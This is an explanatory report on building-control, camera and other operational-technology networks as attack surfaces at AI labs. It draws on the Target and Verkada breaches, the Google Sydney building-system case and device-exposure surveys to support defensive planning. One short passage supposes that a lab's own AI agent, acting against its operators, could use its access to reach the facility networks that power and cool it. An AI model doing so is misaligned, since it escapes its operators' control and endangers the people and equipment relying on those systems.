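# Building management and operational technology networks as attack surfaces at AI labs

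## Facility networks and what an AI lab has to protect

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, fans, circuit breakers and door locks, while information technology (IT) handles data. NIST, the US standards agency, counts building automation and door access control as OT, alongside industrial control systems, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Five federal bodies reused that definition in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. An office's air conditioning controls therefore belong to the same category as a refinery's controls, and they have many of the same weaknesses.

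AI labs, the organizations that train large AI models, need a lot of this equipment. The training chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and without cooling they soon have to shut down. A facility network is any network that serves the building rather than its computing work, and a lab has several kinds.

### What runs in the buildings

An office's building management system (BMS), also known as a building automation system, runs the heating, cooling and lighting and often takes in power monitoring and alarms. Elevators, fire alarms and security cameras have their own controls, which may or may not connect to the BMS. The badge system controls who can open each door. In NIST's description, a reader at the door passes the card's data to a door controller, a central server checks the data against its list of permissions, and the controller then opens the lock or leaves it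 shut. The server, which may be in the building or in a cloud service, also logs every attempt.

A data center has all of this plus heavy equipment: chillers, pumps, switchgear, generators and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to keep servers running through a power cut. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) often run this equipment. These small industrial computers read sensors and switch pumps, valves, motors or breakers according to a stored program, usually with little human involvement.

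Some labs own their data centers, and others lease space in other companies'. The landlord normally runs the cooling and power at a leased site, but its networks may still connect to the tenant's. One group in the Open Compute Project's *Data Center Facility*, an industry program for open data center designs, works on passing readings from operators' building management and power monitoring systems to tenants' corporate networks. Tenants can use the readings to get more work out of each watt, but sharing them this way links two networks with different owners.

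Robotics labs add moving machines, along with their chargers, wireless links and cameras. The robots belong with the facility networks here because they are networked computers that act on the physical world, often in the same rooms as people. A lab might well classify them as research equipment instead.

### One temperature reading, from sensor to remote login

Suppose a sensor in a server room registers 27°C. A wire carries the reading to a controller, a small computer in a plant room or above the ceiling. The controller compares the reading with its set point of 24°C and opens a chilled-water valve or speeds up a fan. This loop can run unattended for years and doesn't need a wider network.

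The wider network exists so that people can see the sensor's reading. Many buildings use BACnet, a common protocol (an agreed format for messages between devices) for heating, cooling and other building equipment. A BACnet controller represents the sensor as an object and stores the reading as that object's "present value", which other machines can retrieve. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) describes a simulation of a small commercial building in which a central controller polled four cooling and ventilation units every 30 seconds during working hours and every 60 seconds at night.

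The controller sends the reading to the BMS server, which collects and stores readings from the whole building, displays them to facilities staff and raises an alarm if one passes a limit. The server also sends commands back to the controller, such as a new set point, a weekend schedule or an order to stop a fan.

An integrator is the contractor that installs and connects building controls, and it often maintains them from outside the building. If the server room overheats overnight, the integrator's technician can log in to the BMS server from home, check the sensor's history and change the set point. Software updates are another reason for such connections, according to *Federal Facility Cybersecurity* (2014), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Remote login saves a site visit, but it also makes the server room's cooling depend on how carefully another company protects its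 passwords.

This chain carries readings out and commands in over the same links. How much harm an intruder could do from any point on it depends on what the devices check before executing a command, and many check very little.

### Why the protection is weak

ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers, designed BACnet and first standardized it in 1995. The manufacturer Modicon devised Modbus, which is common in industrial and power equipment, for its PLCs in 1979. Designers of that period could assume that only machines the installer had connected would be on the network, and neither protocol originally had authentication, a check on who is sending a message. Manzella and Hastings write that any device on a typical BACnet network can read and change values on the others and send them commands. This was more tolerable before many of these networks were connected to corporate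 networks or the internet. Manzella and Hastings cite a count of roughly 31,000 internet-connected BACnet devices in the US.

Hardly anyone uses BACnet Secure Connect, a version of BACnet that adds encryption, according to Manzella and Hastings. CISA said much the same of industrial protocols generally in February 2026, in guidance subtitled "Why Johnny Can't Authenticate." The news site MeriTalk quoted it as saying that secure versions had been available for more than two decades. The agency interviewed equipment owners and operators to find out why they weren't using them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Cost and fear of losing availability were major obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Some owners compromise by "wrapping" the old protocol,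 which means adding a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network, but anything the gateway doesn't cover stays as open as before.

Replacing the equipment would eventually fix this, but OT stays in use for a long time. NIST says IT components usually last three to five years and OT 10 to 15, with some OT systems lasting more than 20. A controller installed when a building opened can still be running after several generations of office laptops have been replaced and its manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Some devices lack the memory or processing power to run encryption.

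Control systems are also harder to patch than office computers because they can't be restarted at short notice. The vendor and the owner both have to test an update before it is installed, and the owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Even looking for flaws is risky, because an ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline, according to CISA. A facilities manager may have good reason to put off a patch, since a bad update could stop the cooling immediately and the attack it is meant to prevent may never happen.

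Responsibility for securing building systems is often unclear. In the federal buildings that GAO studied, the heating and cooling might belong to the government's property agency or a private landlord, while the tenant owned the badge system. In one arrangement GAO illustrated, the tenant's computers sit behind a firewall while the building's control network connects directly to the internet. Nobody at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was assessing the cyber risk to building and badge systems at the nearly 9,000 facilities its protective service guarded. An official of that service told GAO that it had the authority to do so but lacked the expertise. These findings are from 2014 and concern government offices, so they don't show how AI labs manage their buildings today, but duties are split among the landlord, facilities staff and IT department under almost any commercial lease.

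Handing the whole problem to the IT department does not work well either. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), Joe Bush, a controls specialist at the US Army Corps of Engineers, said the Defense Department had tried to apply a security framework written for computers to the controls in its buildings. The framework called for 14-character passwords, but a thermostat takes a four-character PIN. Designers and builders could not turn such rules into anything they could install, so the department wrote separate rules for building controls, which cut the list for a low-impact system from about 900 items to about 150. The new rules include step-by-step directions for contractors on changing default passwords, which suggests that some of the gaps were basic.

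### Keeping networks apart

If the devices cannot protect themselves, operators can only control what can reach them. Segmentation divides networks so that a break-in on one does not give access to another. It is meant to stop lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first machine they reach to others on connected networks. An air gap goes further, leaving no network connection between a protected system and the outside.

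Engineers who run industrial plants have segmented their networks for decades, as CISA acknowledges, mainly for safety and reliability, which put OT ahead of much of IT. The separation is hard to maintain. Someone adds a connection for convenience, or a firewall rule ends up allowing more than its author intended, and the network diagram no longer matches the actual network. CISA tells buyers to avoid products whose security depends on assuming the network is isolated. Isolation also does little against a person who is already inside. GAO recounts that in 2009 a guard at a hospital near Dallas put malware on hospital computers, including one that ran the heating and cooling on two floors.

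Discussions of industrial security tend to focus on intruders who enter through office computers and move laterally toward the machinery. NIST also warns that intruders can use OT as an entry point to an organization's IT. For an AI lab, this second route deserves at least as much attention, because the lab's most valuable possession is data.

### Model weights, AI agents and the five security levels

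An AI lab has to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them has the model and pays only to run it, not to train it. The research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone. The thief takes a copy, which can be copied again, and the owner cannot disable it the way they could cancel a stolen password. By RAND's count, at least one model among the best of its day has already leaked beyond recall, and arguably a second has too. The size of the files gives defenders one advantage. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than the theft of a short document.

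A lab also has to consider its own AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and computers to take actions over many steps. A human hacker usually has to get into the lab's systems first, but an agent working for the lab is already running on them, with whatever access its task requires. If an agent acted against its operators' wishes, it might reach the facility networks, which control the power and cooling that keep it running.

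RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale of five security levels, according to the attacker that the protection should defeat:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and attackers who try everyone at once.
- **SL2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity and spend only moderate effort on any one target.
- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
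- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the sort they can run more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. But its expectations cover building equipment even at SL3, where a lab should monitor and secure its full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners."

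### Three roles for a facility network

A facility network can play three roles in an incident, and they threaten different things.

A facility network can be a way in for intruders. An intruder may move from a building system to the computers that hold data, or use a compromised badge system to open a door. Security officials and experts whom GAO interviewed named both possibilities. In judging such a case, it matters a great deal whether the intruder actually crossed from the facility network to something else or merely could have.

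A facility network can be **a means of damage**. GAO's interviewees mentioned harm to temperature-sensitive equipment, such as in data centers, as well as loss of power, fire alarms that sound falsely or fail to sound, and evacuations. An attacker who stops the cooling can interrupt a training run without accessing the weights, and a fire system that fails puts lives at risk.

A facility network can also be **a source or carrier of information**, a role GAO's interviewees did not list. Cameras show screens and faces, and badge logs record who comes and goes. The network can also serve as a covert channel, a way of passing data through something not meant to carry it. Manzella and Hastings describe an earlier dataset of simulated BACnet traffic in which some attacks hid extra data alongside valid messages. This role matters most where a lab relies on isolation, because an isolated computer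 still needs power and cooling.

One break-in may involve more than one role. For example, an intruder on a badge server could read the log and also open a door. Public cases of any kind are probably a small fraction of actual incidents. Only one of the 851 control-system incidents reported to DHS between fiscal year 2010 and August 2014 came from a federal agency, and a DHS director told GAO that unclear reporting rules may have been part of the reason.

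## The Target breach of 2013 and the refrigeration contractor's login

In November and December 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and up to 70 million customer records from the US retailer Target. They got in with a refrigeration contractor's login. There is no public evidence that they touched Target's air conditioning, although people often say they broke in through it.

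Most of the detail comes from two sources. The journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014) broke the news of the breach and later named the contractor, relying on unnamed people close to the investigation. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), published that March, reconstructed the attack from media reports and expert analyses, with no forensic work of its own. Many of its footnotes lead back to Krebs, so agreement between the two accounts is weak corroboration. The report's own contribution is an analysis of where Target could have stopped the attack. Target's testimony and a later investigation by state governments are stronger evidence on the points they cover.

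### From an email to the cash registers

The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, was a small refrigeration and heating company in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. According to a second KrebsOnSecurity article (2014), it received a malicious email at least two months before the card thefts. Two sources said the email carried Citadel, a program that steals passwords, but Krebs could not confirm this. Investigators told Krebs that Fazio's main defense was the free version of a malware scanner, which runs only on request and is not licensed for business use. The attackers probably didn't target Fazio specifically. Krebs explained that such emails often go out in bulk, and the senders look through their victims afterward for useful ones.

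The intruders used the stolen credentials to enter Target's network. Krebs's sources dated the entry to November 15, but Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave November 12 in his *Written Testimony* (2014). The Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017) reports that state investigators also dated it to "on or about" November 12. The earlier date is better supported because Target and the states had access to evidence that Krebs's readers cannot check.

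None of these accounts fully explains how the intruders got from there to the cash registers. In March 2014 Mulligan said Target was still investigating how they had moved through the system with "higher-level credentials." A former member of Target's security team told Krebs that Target's administrators probably used their internal accounts to run the contractors' billing system, so its server must have had some connection to the rest of the corporate network. The states found only that the intruders had used the contractor's credentials to exploit weaknesses in Target's system.

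Krebs reported that the intruders first tested their malware on a small number of registers and had spread it to most of Target's registers by the end of November. The malware copied card data from a register's memory before the data was encrypted. Other malware moved the data to servers inside Target's network and then to computers outside it. The Senate staff cited a security company's analysis that the transfers began on December 2 and totaled 11 gigabytes over two weeks. The malware sent data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with normal workday traffic.

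The 70 million customer records held names, postal and email addresses and phone numbers, many of them incomplete. In 2014 the Senate staff could not tell how the intruders had reached the records, but the state investigators later traced them to a customer service database. The Senate staff put the number of victims at up to 110 million by adding the two thefts. Mulligan testified that at least 12 million customers were in both groups, which lowers the maximum to about 98 million.

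### The alerts that Target's staff set aside

Target's security software flagged the data-stealing malware on November 30, two days before the transfers apparently began. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. Businessweek interviewed more than 10 former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). The Senate staff relied largely on this investigation for their account of the alerts. Businessweek's account is among the better-supported press claims they used, because Target confirmed its central point on the day it was published.

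Target said its staff evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up," though writers often say the company ignored the alerts. Mulligan testified that Target's systems logged more than a billion events on an average day and that software narrowed these to a few hundred for security staff to review. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary." In the Inquirer's article, two outside specialists said that Target probably received hundreds like it every day. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. The same specialists said the vast majority of customers switch it off because it sometimes mistakes harmless data for malware and blocks email and web traffic.

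Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department, which told the company on December 12 about suspicious activity involving cards used at its stores. Three days later Target found the malware and removed it from nearly all its registers. It made the breach public on December 19, a day after Krebs reported it. An outside assessor had certified Target as compliant with the card industry's security standard on September 20 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*), less than eight weeks before the break-in.

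### What the login was for

When Krebs named Fazio on February 5, 2014, it wasn't clear why a heating and refrigeration company needed access to Target's network. A security expert at a large retailer suggested it was because big chains often monitor temperatures and energy use in their stores, and vendors log in remotely to maintain the software. The expert was describing common practice in retail, but readers could easily take this as an account of what had happened at Target.

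Fazio issued a statement the next day, which the blogger Dissent (2014) reprinted in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*. The company wrote that it connected to Target's systems only to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects, and that it did not remotely monitor or control heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target. SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* reported the denial but also quoted several security executives who still discussed heating controls that shared a network with cash registers.

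Fazio had an obvious interest in playing down its role, and investigators disputed its claim in the same statement that its security fully complied with industry practices. But the other evidence mostly supports Fazio's account of what the connection was for. A former Target employee told Krebs that nearly all contractors used an external billing system and a portal for projects and contracts. Mulligan testified that the stolen credentials gave access to the "outermost portion" of the network.

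In 2015, however, Krebs described the stolen login as one that Fazio's technicians used for a virtual private network, an encrypted connection into a company's internal network. If that is right, Fazio may have had broader access than a billing website would need, but that would not mean the intruders reached the cooling controls.

The Target breach therefore provides evidence about contractor accounts and network segmentation but little about the security of building equipment, because the intruders might have done just as well with a caterer's login to the same billing system.

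### Weak barriers inside the network

Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to test its networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, but Target would neither confirm nor deny that they were genuine. Once inside the core network, Verizon's testers found "no controls limiting their access to any system," including the registers. Within a week, they also cracked 86 percent of the roughly 547,000 passwords they had collected.

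Hired testers once broke into a deli scale and used it to communicate with cash registers in a different store. The scale is a better example of overlooked equipment as a way in than anything the thieves are known to have done.

These findings make Target's treatment of its contractors look worse. Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company rated vendors by risk and did not evaluate those it considered low-risk (*Senate Hearing 113-531*). Target required two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) from anyone with access to the payment network, as card industry rules demanded. A former manager of Target's vendors told Krebs that other contractors rarely had to use it.

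Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in Target's defense that it had no need to require two-factor logins from everyone if it believed it had properly separated the payment network from everything else. That is reasonable, but it makes the arrangement depend entirely on the separation. Certification did not establish whether the separation worked, and Litan noted that the card standard didn't require separate networks for payment and other business.

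Verizon also tested Target's network from the outside in February 2014 and could not take control of any of the systems it tried. This is consistent with a network that was much harder to enter than to move around in, but Target had been making repairs for weeks by then, so the result doesn't show how strong the outer defenses were in November 2013.

### What Target changed and what it paid

In April 2014, Target reported that it had shut off vendor access to the server involved in the breach, disabled multiple vendor accounts and reset 445,000 employee and contractor passwords (Target, 2014). It said it had also tightened the firewall rules between parts of its network, extended two-factor authentication and set its registers to run only approved software.

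Mulligan told the senators that various security teams reported to several executives at the time of the breach. The chief information officer resigned in March 2014, and Target began looking for a chief information security officer, according to National Jeweler. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement required the company to segment its cardholder data from the rest of its network, use two-factor authentication for certain accounts and put an executive in charge of its security program.

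By January 2017 the breach had cost Target $292 million, or $202 million after insurance (Target, 2017). *Breaking the Target* (2017) puts card issuers' costs for reissuing cards alone at over $200 million. The two totals may overlap, because banks sued Target to recover those costs. Target also spent $100 million on chip-based cards and payment terminals, a project it had already planned and brought forward.

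### Contractor accounts at an AI lab

The contractors that look after an AI lab's cooling, power and security may have two kinds of account. One lets them operate or maintain equipment, like the integrator's remote login to a BMS server. The other is for paperwork such as invoices, work orders and building plans. The Target intruders appear to have needed only a paperwork account, though a lab worried about its facility networks would naturally start with the equipment accounts. A lab could isolate its chillers perfectly and still have a supplier portal that shares a server, or an administrator's password, with its corporate network.

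A contractor's trade is therefore a poor guide to how much damage someone could do with its account. Target could reasonably have regarded a regional refrigeration company as low-risk. It is more useful to know what someone could reach with the account's stolen password, which a lab can learn only by testing, as Verizon did. A lab also can't count on a small contractor to notice that its password has been stolen. Two-factor authentication is one protection the lab can impose itself, and the Senate staff thought it might have stopped the Target intruders at the login.

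Model weights would be harder to steal in one respect, because the files are so large. The Target intruders took 11 gigabytes in two weeks, and at that rate a single terabyte would take about three and a half years. But the rate probably reflects the amount of card data available, since nothing suggests they had reached the limit of the connection. Even a transfer that is easy to notice can succeed if staff judge the warnings unimportant, as Target's did.

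A lab would also be less likely than Target was to hear about the theft from someone else. Criminals used the stolen cards, which left a trail that led the authorities back to Target. Someone who stole model weights could run the model privately and leave no comparable trail.

Some of a lab's contractors may also have more access than Fazio did, such as an integrator that can change the cooling settings remotely. Fazio's account, by the contractor's own description, controlled no equipment, so the Target case doesn't show how likely an attack is through an account that does.

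## Google's Sydney office in 2013 and the exposure surveys of 2025 and 2026

In May 2013, two researchers at the security company Cylance described logging in over the internet to the building management system of a Google office in Sydney. They had the administrator's password and could see the heating and cooling controls, but they changed nothing and reported the problem to Google. The intruders who breached Target six months later, by contrast, are not known to have reached its building controls.

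Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle found the Google office's system by chance while Cylance was scanning the internet for vulnerable control systems, according to Cylance's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013). The system used Niagara, a platform from the Honeywell subsidiary Tridium that brings equipment from different manufacturers into one interface. Its login page carried the name "GoogleWharf7," and a web search showed that Wharf 7 was a Google office, as Greentech Media's *Hackers Penetrate Google's Building Management System* reports.

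### What the researchers saw and what they left alone

The office was running a slightly outdated version of Niagara. A known flaw let the researchers copy a file of every user's name and password, and they had a tool that could decode the passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers hack Google’s Australian office building* gives the administrator's password as "anyonesguess." A stronger password would probably have made no difference, because the researchers got it from the file.

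Tridium had issued patches the year before, according to iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system*, but nobody had installed them at Wharf 7. Tridium had taken a year to release its patch after the researchers told it about the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Building Control System Google Found Hackable*.

Once logged in, Rios and McCorkle could view floor and roof plans, piping, alarms and equipment schedules. One screen showed the third-floor water pipes and what Infosecurity Magazine took to be a leak in the south kitchen. Another had a button they could not identify, and they wrote that they "were afraid to test it." Pressing it might have stopped equipment that people in the building depended on.

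They also did not take root access (complete control of the device's operating system), though they said they could have. In its headline, iTnews reported that they had gained root, and SecurityWeek reported that they had full control of the building's security, heating and cooling. The researchers' own post supports a narrower claim, that they had administrator rights over the building management system and had not tried any of its controls.

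Google took the system offline quickly. According to iTnews, Google told Wired that the system was not connected to the corporate network or to other automation systems and could not control electricity or elevators. Rios partly confirmed this, telling Threatpost that the device mainly controlled heating and cooling. He said the same product ran fire, security, elevator and door systems at other companies, so the result could have been worse elsewhere.

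Google said the device was cut off from the corporate network, but no other source supports this. Greentech Media wrote that the researchers said they could have reached other systems on the same network, but the remark it quotes in support is about gaining root access to the device itself. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker could have reached other systems through the Sydney device. Of the three roles a facility network can play, the Sydney system could have been a means of damage and was certainly a source of information about the building.

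Cylance did not say who had installed the system. According to NDTV's *Honeywell control systems vulnerable to cyber attacks*, Rios and McCorkle said in a separate presentation that many Niagara customers did not realize their systems were on the internet, because outside contractors had installed them. Staff normally ran the equipment from inside the building, and the internet connection remained as a backup. This would explain how Google overlooked the air conditioning system at Wharf 7, but there is no evidence that it happened this way.

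### How common such systems were

Rios and McCorkle counted more than 25,000 internet-facing Niagara systems in 2013. Threatpost noted that Tridium claimed over 245,000 installations worldwide, so about one in ten may have been reachable if the two figures measure the same thing. According to IT Business Edge's *HVAC Under Attack*, the US government's computer emergency team had reported attacks on Tridium's software, and the trade press covered them a month before the Google story.

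*Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (2019) listed 46,806 internet addresses on which Niagara's usual port was open. A port is a numbered entry point for network traffic, and unrelated software can use the same number, so the increase since 2013 may not be real. In *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020), 68,166 Dutch devices had an open port that might have belonged to an industrial system, but only 989 turned out to be industrial devices, so the port count was almost 70 times too high.

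### TrendAI's survey around US data centers

In 2026, the security company TrendAI tried to measure exposure around data centers. It took the coordinates of 1,063 US sites from a Business Insider investigation, which had compiled them from permits, utility filings and other public records. It then searched Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which devices respond, for building and industrial controls within 1 kilometer of each site. TrendAI did not contact the devices itself. Its report, *An Invisible Attack Surface*, says the company kept 6,300 of about 74,000 records after filtering out decoys, web servers and other false matches.

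The 6,300 devices shared 3,991 internet addresses. One address can serve several devices, but only 143 of these addresses responded on more than one industrial protocol, so it isn't obvious why the two totals differ so much. The number of addresses may be a safer guide to the number of separate installations.

About 81 percent of the devices used BACnet or Niagara's own protocol, so most were building controls, not factory equipment. Of the Niagara systems, 434 still ran NiagaraAX, the generation of software that Google's office used in 2013. Tridium no longer issues security updates for it. An intruder could connect to many of the devices and, without logging in, learn room names such as "Server Room 3-East," equipment counts and, in some cases, the names of maintenance contacts.

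The survey's main weakness is that TrendAI doesn't know where the devices are. Location databases place an internet address wherever the internet provider registered the block it belongs to, which might be a regional office or the middle of a city. In TrendAI's example, a database might place a controller in a Manhattan office and another in a Bronx warehouse both at City Hall. Fifteen clusters at or near official city-center coordinates account for 5,788 of the surveyed devices, or 92 percent, and 925 devices share a single point.

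TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot match devices to buildings. A device "within 1 kilometer" of a data center may be anywhere in its internet provider's service area, and the data center may just be near the point where the provider registers its customers. The survey can also miss devices, because Shodan will place a rural data center's controllers in a distant city if their internet provider is registered there.

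TrendAI nevertheless argues that the limitation "strengthens our core finding," because the devices are real and are in the same markets as data centers. But San Jose and New York also have thousands of offices, hotels and hospitals with building controls. The survey is decent evidence that many building systems in large US cities are reachable from the internet, but weak evidence about data centers. Publicity for the research tends to omit this distinction. For example, the description of CyberWire's sponsored interview *The Hidden Attack Surface Inside Data Centers* (2026) calls the systems "associated with" US data centers.

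The best evidence that some data centers are exposed is 16 devices made by Vertiv or sold under its Liebert brand. These brands specialize in precision cooling and backup power for computer rooms, so TrendAI infers that the devices belong to data centers and not to their neighbors. That is plausible for at least some of the devices, but a hospital or bank with a server room may buy the same equipment.

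### Are newer data centers more exposed?

TrendAI found exposed devices near newer data centers more often than near older ones. The rate was 13.1 percent for data centers first permitted in 2021 or later and 4.9 percent for those first permitted before 2010. TrendAI suggests this is because builders now work in a hurry, newer controls come ready for remote access, and dense racks of AI chips need more elaborate cooling.

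These percentages are based on small counts, 43 of 327 newer sites and 13 of 266 older ones. Across all ages, only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had any listed device within 1 kilometer. Readers who see only the headline figures could easily assume that every site has about six exposed devices.

The sites are not independent cases, because all 6,300 devices fall on 82 points on the map. If several new data centers stand near one of those points, they all count as exposed because of where an internet provider registered its addresses, not because of anything their builders did. The gap between old and new data centers would be hard to put down to chance if the sites were independent, but since they are not, it may reflect geography alone. A survey would have to identify the building each device was in to show whether age or geography explains the gap.

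TrendAI also calls the sites permitted since 2021 "AI-era" data centers because of when they were built. The survey did not check which of them run AI.

### Claroty's count from inside data centers

Claroty, which sells security software for physical equipment, avoided the location problem by studying devices already known to be in data centers. Its *State of CPS Security* covers 750,805 of them in what Claroty calls some of the world's biggest facilities. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, a term that overlaps heavily with OT.) Claroty does not say how many facilities it studied or how it chose them. If the facilities are Claroty's customers, they already pay for this kind of monitoring and may not be typical.

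Claroty classed 174,577 of the devices as data center infrastructure, which includes power, cooling and fire equipment, and found 993 of them directly exposed to the internet. It gives the share as 0.4 percent, but 993 out of 174,577 is about 0.6 percent. Direct exposure is rare by either figure. Ordinary IT equipment in the same data centers was exposed more often, at 3 percent.

Claroty puts more weight on devices that are "one hop away," meaning that they communicate with another system that makes risky outbound connections to the internet. For example, a temperature controller with no internet connection of its own is one hop away if it sends its readings to a BMS server that passes them to a manufacturer's cloud service over a poorly protected link. By this measure, 32,157 infrastructure devices, or 18 percent, were at risk.

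| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 41% |
| Heating and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 33% |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 20% |
| BMS | 39,335 | 266 | 14% |
| All data center infrastructure | 174,577 | 993 | 18% |

Power distribution units, which feed electricity to the server racks, had the highest share. Someone who controlled them could switch off the racks without interfering with the cooling. Building management systems, which Claroty describes as having some of the riskiest weaknesses, were below average for one-hop exposure but made up more than a quarter of the directly exposed devices.

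It is easy to read too much into the one-hop figure, because an intruder would first have to take over the system in between, and Claroty reports no test of how often that would work. Claroty also describes the neighboring system inconsistently, in some passages as one that makes risky outbound connections and in others as "internet-exposed." A server that only makes outbound connections is usually harder to attack than one that accepts connections from anyone, so it would help to know how many of the 32,157 devices were next to each kind.

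An intruder who got that far would often face weak defenses. Claroty found that 88 percent of building management systems used insecure protocols, most often BACnet, and 40 percent ran outdated firmware, the software built into a device. Only about 1 percent had a flaw that attackers were known to have used, but an intruder hardly needs a flaw where BACnet devices accept commands from anyone on the network.

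These percentages come from a table that counts 66,395 building management systems, while the table of one-hop exposure counts 39,335. Claroty does not explain the difference. One table may use a broader definition, but until that is clear, readers cannot safely combine the tables, for example to estimate how many systems are both one hop away and running an insecure protocol.

TrendAI and Claroty both have a commercial interest in alarming readers. TrendAI names its own platform throughout its recommendations, and two of Claroty's four recommendations, exposure management and threat detection, are products it sells. This interest helps explain why TrendAI leads with 6,300 devices rather than the 963 sites that had none nearby, and why Claroty built its report around a looser measure after finding that very few devices were directly exposed. It is no reason to think either company invented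 its numbers.

### Checking the surveys against an academic scan

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) is a partial check by researchers with no product to sell. Rodda works for Australia's defense science agency and Mavroudis for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center. They searched for 15 common industrial and building protocols and found 68,243 exposed devices worldwide, with the largest concentrations in North America and Europe.

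TrendAI's total looks plausible beside Rodda and Mavroudis's. Without the 1,453 devices it found through Niagara's protocol, which Rodda and Mavroudis did not search for, TrendAI has about 4,850 devices. That is roughly 7 percent of the academic total, a believable share for the centers of large American cities. But the comparison can't confirm much, because both studies used Shodan, and anything it misses or mislabels could affect both. Rodda and Mavroudis also warn that some of their devices may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and that owners can disguise a device's location by routing its traffic through another place.

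Other companies' worldwide totals vary so much that they are hard to use. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* has more than twice as many devices as the academic scan, and Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) has nearly 20 million for 2024, almost 300 times as many as the scan. The companies must be counting different things. They also disagree about the trend. Palo Alto Networks describes a surge from 6 million devices in 2023, while the title of Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) includes the phrase "flat counts." Anyone who quotes one of these totals should say what counted as a device.

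The academic scan supports the Sydney office's lesson more firmly on patching. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 controllers of one common model that still had a serious flaw more than seven years after its disclosure. Nearly 200 had not received a patch available since July 2021, and the manufacturer still offered the vulnerable version for download. About half of the Siemens controllers they examined in detail also lacked updates. These were industrial controllers, not air conditioning systems, but the owners of both have much the same reasons to delay patching.

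Exposed equipment has also become easier to find since 2013, so an owner can no longer count on a control panel going unnoticed among millions of other devices. Rios and McCorkle recognized Google's system by the name on its login page. Rodda and Mavroudis report that Shodan now takes screenshots of what it finds, automatically labels the ones that look like industrial control screens, and reads the text in them.

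### Offices, landlords and separate internet lines

None of these studies identifies an exposed building system at an AI lab. Together, they suggest that a lab's offices are more likely than its data centers to have one. Google's exposed system was in an office, and most of the devices TrendAI found are probably in ordinary commercial buildings. In the data centers Claroty studied, direct exposure was well under 1 percent. The people who can log in to the systems holding a lab's model weights mostly work in offices, although labs tend to think of the data center as the place that holds the weights.

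A lab could have trouble finding such a system on its own. Most of the devices TrendAI found were on business internet lines from companies such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, rather than on a data center's own network. TrendAI explains that facilities teams often install building controls without involving the IT department and connect them to whatever service is available. In a leased office, the line may belong to the landlord. A security team that scans only the lab's own internet addresses would then miss the controls that run the office's air conditioning.

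The lab has to ask the landlord and the integrator which internet lines the building controls use and who can log in through them. TrendAI recommends that tenants raise this while negotiating the lease, when they have the most bargaining power. Integrators can keep their remote access if they connect through an encrypted and authenticated link instead of a login page that anyone on the internet can reach. This setup would have kept Rios and McCorkle from reaching the Sydney system the way they did, even with the patch missing.

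Blocking direct access from the internet does less to protect equipment that Claroty counts as one hop away, because that equipment connects to the internet through another machine that may need to be online. The lab or its landlord then has to limit what that machine can send to the controllers. For instance, a server that only collects temperatures does not need to be able to change them.

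## Security cameras: the Verkada breach of 2021 and a ransomware case of 2025

A cloud-managed security camera connects outward to its manufacturer's servers, and the owner watches the video through the manufacturer's website. The building therefore doesn't need a login page that anyone on the internet can open, such as the one Google's Sydney office had, but the manufacturer's staff may be able to watch the video too. In March 2021, intruders took over a support account at Verkada, a California camera company, and used it to gain access to live video from more than 150,000 customer cameras.

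A security camera is a computer on its owner's network, so an intruder who hacks it may be able to attack other machines from it. The intruder can also see whatever is in front of the camera, which in an office might be screens, whiteboards, keypads and the daily routines of staff. The Verkada intruders could have done harm in both ways, but they mostly just viewed video from the cameras.

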